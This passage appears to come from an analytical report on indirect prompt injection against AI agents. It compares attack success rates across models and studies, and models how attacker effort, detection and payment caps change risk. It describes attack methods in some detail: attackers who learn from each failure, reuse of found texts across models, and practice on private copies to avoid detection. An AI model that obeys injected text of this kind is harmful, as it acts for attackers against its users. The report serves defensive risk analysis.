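| Claude Opus 5 | IPI, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
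| Claude Opus 5, extended thinking | Shade, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, extended thinking | Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, 1,810 attacks | | 27.0% within 15 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | IPI, 1,810 attacks | | 8.5% within 15 | |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models resist attacks much better than their older ones. The comparison between companies is less certain because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on and used a different set of attacks.

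OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks from GPT-Red, up from 96.23 percent. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had probably learned to resist similar attacks.

Anthropic says that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because the model was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the IPI attacks.

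Risk can vary widely between scenarios. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, while 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The probes made the attack harder to find, roughly halving the success rate, but 200 attempts were still enough to break one scenario. They had a larger effect in the coding test, reducing the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. Shade had practised for the coding test on older models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might break more scenarios.

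In another test, professional attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 browser-use scenarios. Without safeguards, they broke 11 scenarios. None of the attacks worked when the probes ran together with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of improvement, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, it is consistent with ten attempts breaking as many as 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. The test also doesn't show what would happen with 1,000 attempts.

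### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker may learn something from each failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The defending model did a job such as sorting support tickets or judging a paper, and the attacking model wrote part of what the defender read. After each failed round, the attacker saw the defender's response and tried again, up to 15 times, while the defender started afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

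| Defender | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. A test that stopped after one round would have shown almost no risk and almost no difference between the models.

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned. Each defender faced 315 contests, so a first-round rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1 percent, and 15 independent tries at 1 percent would succeed 14 percent of the time. A separate experiment shows that they did learn in three of the scenarios. With the same number of tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not see them won none of 36.

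Memory helps the defender too. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started fresh each time and in 17 of 54 when it kept the earlier rounds in memory. When Jain and colleagues also adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, 8 of 54 succeeded. An email assistant that handles each message in a new session lacks this advantage.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a larger run of two scenarios, Opus 4.6 revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. But Gemini accepted a forged change to a paper's review scores in 26 of 60, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. An attacker who knows which model an assistant runs on can choose a goal that the model is less likely to resist.

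The effect was also uneven when the researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The forged review scores went from 13 successes in 45 contests to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph.

The defenders in this study had no tools. An attack succeeded if it produced a forbidden output, such as a secret or an approval, so the rates don't directly measure harmful actions.

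### How much search does a working attack take?

Public competitions give a rough idea of how much effort people need to find attacks. Gray Swan collected the ART attacks in an arena with thousands of participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

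On average, one attempt in 31 succeeded. The rate was about one in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They found successful attacks on Gemini in all 37 main scenarios, but on Opus in only 13, after about 12,000 attempts. Better resistance thus made successful attacks around 17 times rarer and, at that level of effort, kept participants from triggering many of the harmful actions.

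Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. Unlike a stranger sending an email, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call to target.

Finding an attack may take a lot of effort, but reusing it takes little. When 2,679 successful attacks were rerun on every model, at least half of those that had worked on any given one of the more resistant models worked on it again. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, written to look like the controls of a simulation, covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

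In Jain and colleagues' study, replaying a successful sequence of texts worked 67 percent of the time against the same model and 12 percent of the time against a different one. So an attacker who practises on a private copy of an assistant can expect many of the attacks that work there to work on the target's copy. But both studies replayed each attack on the task it was written for. It is less clear how often a text would still work with a different inbox and user request, although the group of 63 suggests that some texts need only small edits.

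Automation also makes attacks easier to find. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same competition, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. A mitigation that relies on attackers lacking skill or patience will lose much of its value if criminals obtain a comparable program.

### Is a 1 percent failure rate acceptable?

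Developers of commercial agents generally treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which The Decoder dates to December 2025. Anthropic described its Opus 4.5 results as "meaningful progress" and said it was not presenting them "to claim the problem is solved". In its later card for Opus 5, Anthropic gives a reason to think a low attack success rate still protects people: attackers in the tests get many tries at a known target, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and they risk detection with each try.

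Willison rejects filters that miss 1 percent of attacks because he holds agents to the standard of ordinary application security, where "99% is a failing grade". If websites had used a method that missed 1 percent of SQL injections, he argued, attackers would have broken into them almost at once.

They agree that some attacks will get through, but disagree about how many tries an attacker gets and what the attacker loses when one fails. A program that scans websites for SQL injection can send thousands of requests and read the response to each, at almost no expense. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may get little feedback and have to wait days for the agent to read the next email, so the SQL comparison exaggerates the danger in this respect. The comparison fits much better once the attacker has a private copy of the agent to practise on.

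Websites could also use parameterised queries, a better option that barely reduced their usefulness, so accepting a 1 percent failure rate would have been foolish. Willison's standard seems right for agent tasks that have a comparable option, such as an approved list of payees for someone who pays the same few bills every month. For a task that depends on unverified text, the alternative to a 1 percent failure rate may be giving up the task.

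### What attackers do at present

The web scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues suggest that most people who plant injections on public pages aren't searching for a way past any defence. If attackers plant a fixed text and move on, the expected number of victims is the number of agents that read the text multiplied by the share that obey it, so halving that share halves the harm.

This supports the developers' position, but only for attackers of this kind. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Such tools could let many people who lack the skill to find attacks use ones that another person found.

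Web scans show that many current attackers make little effort. But the scans count planted texts rather than losses, and they miss attacks sent by email or through a company's own systems. They therefore can't show how much damage the mitigations have prevented, or what a well-funded attacker does against a particular company.

### When does a higher search cost protect the user?

Detection changes the value of making attacks rarer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt gets the attacker caught or blocked with probability *q*. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

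*p* / ( *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* ).

| Success rate per attempt | No detection | 1% of failures detected | 10% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

A lower success rate only delays an attacker who can keep trying undetected, but with even modest detection it greatly reduces the chance that the attack ever succeeds. Safety training and filters therefore help a company more if it logs and investigates suspicious tool results than if it discards the evidence. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts and that the attack is able to succeed in the given case, so the numbers are only illustrative.

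Practising on a private copy brings *q* close to zero for most of the search. If the copy uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model might still notice, because it receives every failed text. Practising on a downloaded model avoids this, but the competition results suggest that attacks found on weak open models rarely work on the most resistant commercial ones.

For an attacker who wants money, the number of potential victims matters as well. Let *C* be the cost of finding a working text, *N* the number of targets that read it before somebody blocks it, *r* the chance that it works on each, and *v* the average gain from a success. The attack pays if

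*N* *r* *v* > *C*.

Suppose a text costs $10,000 to find, works on half of its targets and earns $200 each time it works. The attacker needs more than 100 targets to make a profit. If better training raises the search cost to $100,000, the attacker needs more than 1,000. Quick detection and patching help keep *N*, the number of targets, small, and they work best against texts posted in public, where defenders can find them too.

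But by the same arithmetic, widely used agents could attract attackers. Anthropic warns that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing particular victims. When *N* is in the millions, even a very expensive search can be profitable. Failures would also tend to happen at the same time, because agents that share a model share its weaknesses. The average failure rate over a year could be low even if a new text worked on a large share of agents in one day.

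At the other extreme, the attacker has a single valuable target. If a company's payment agent can transfer $1 million and a malicious text has an even chance of working, an attacker could spend nearly $500,000 on finding that text and still expect a profit. In measurements so far, finding one has taken a person or a program a few hundred attempts, which would hardly deter an attacker with this much to gain.

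Limiting an agent's authority lowers *v*, which can make search cost matter again. If the user caps payments to new accounts at $200 a day, the attacker who would have spent $500,000 on one company now expects about $100 a day from it until somebody notices. To break even on a text that costs $10,000 to find, the attacker would need to use it undetected against that company for 100 days, or use it on many more victims. The cap doesn't make the text harder to find, but it keeps the harm per victim small even if attackers find a new one every week.
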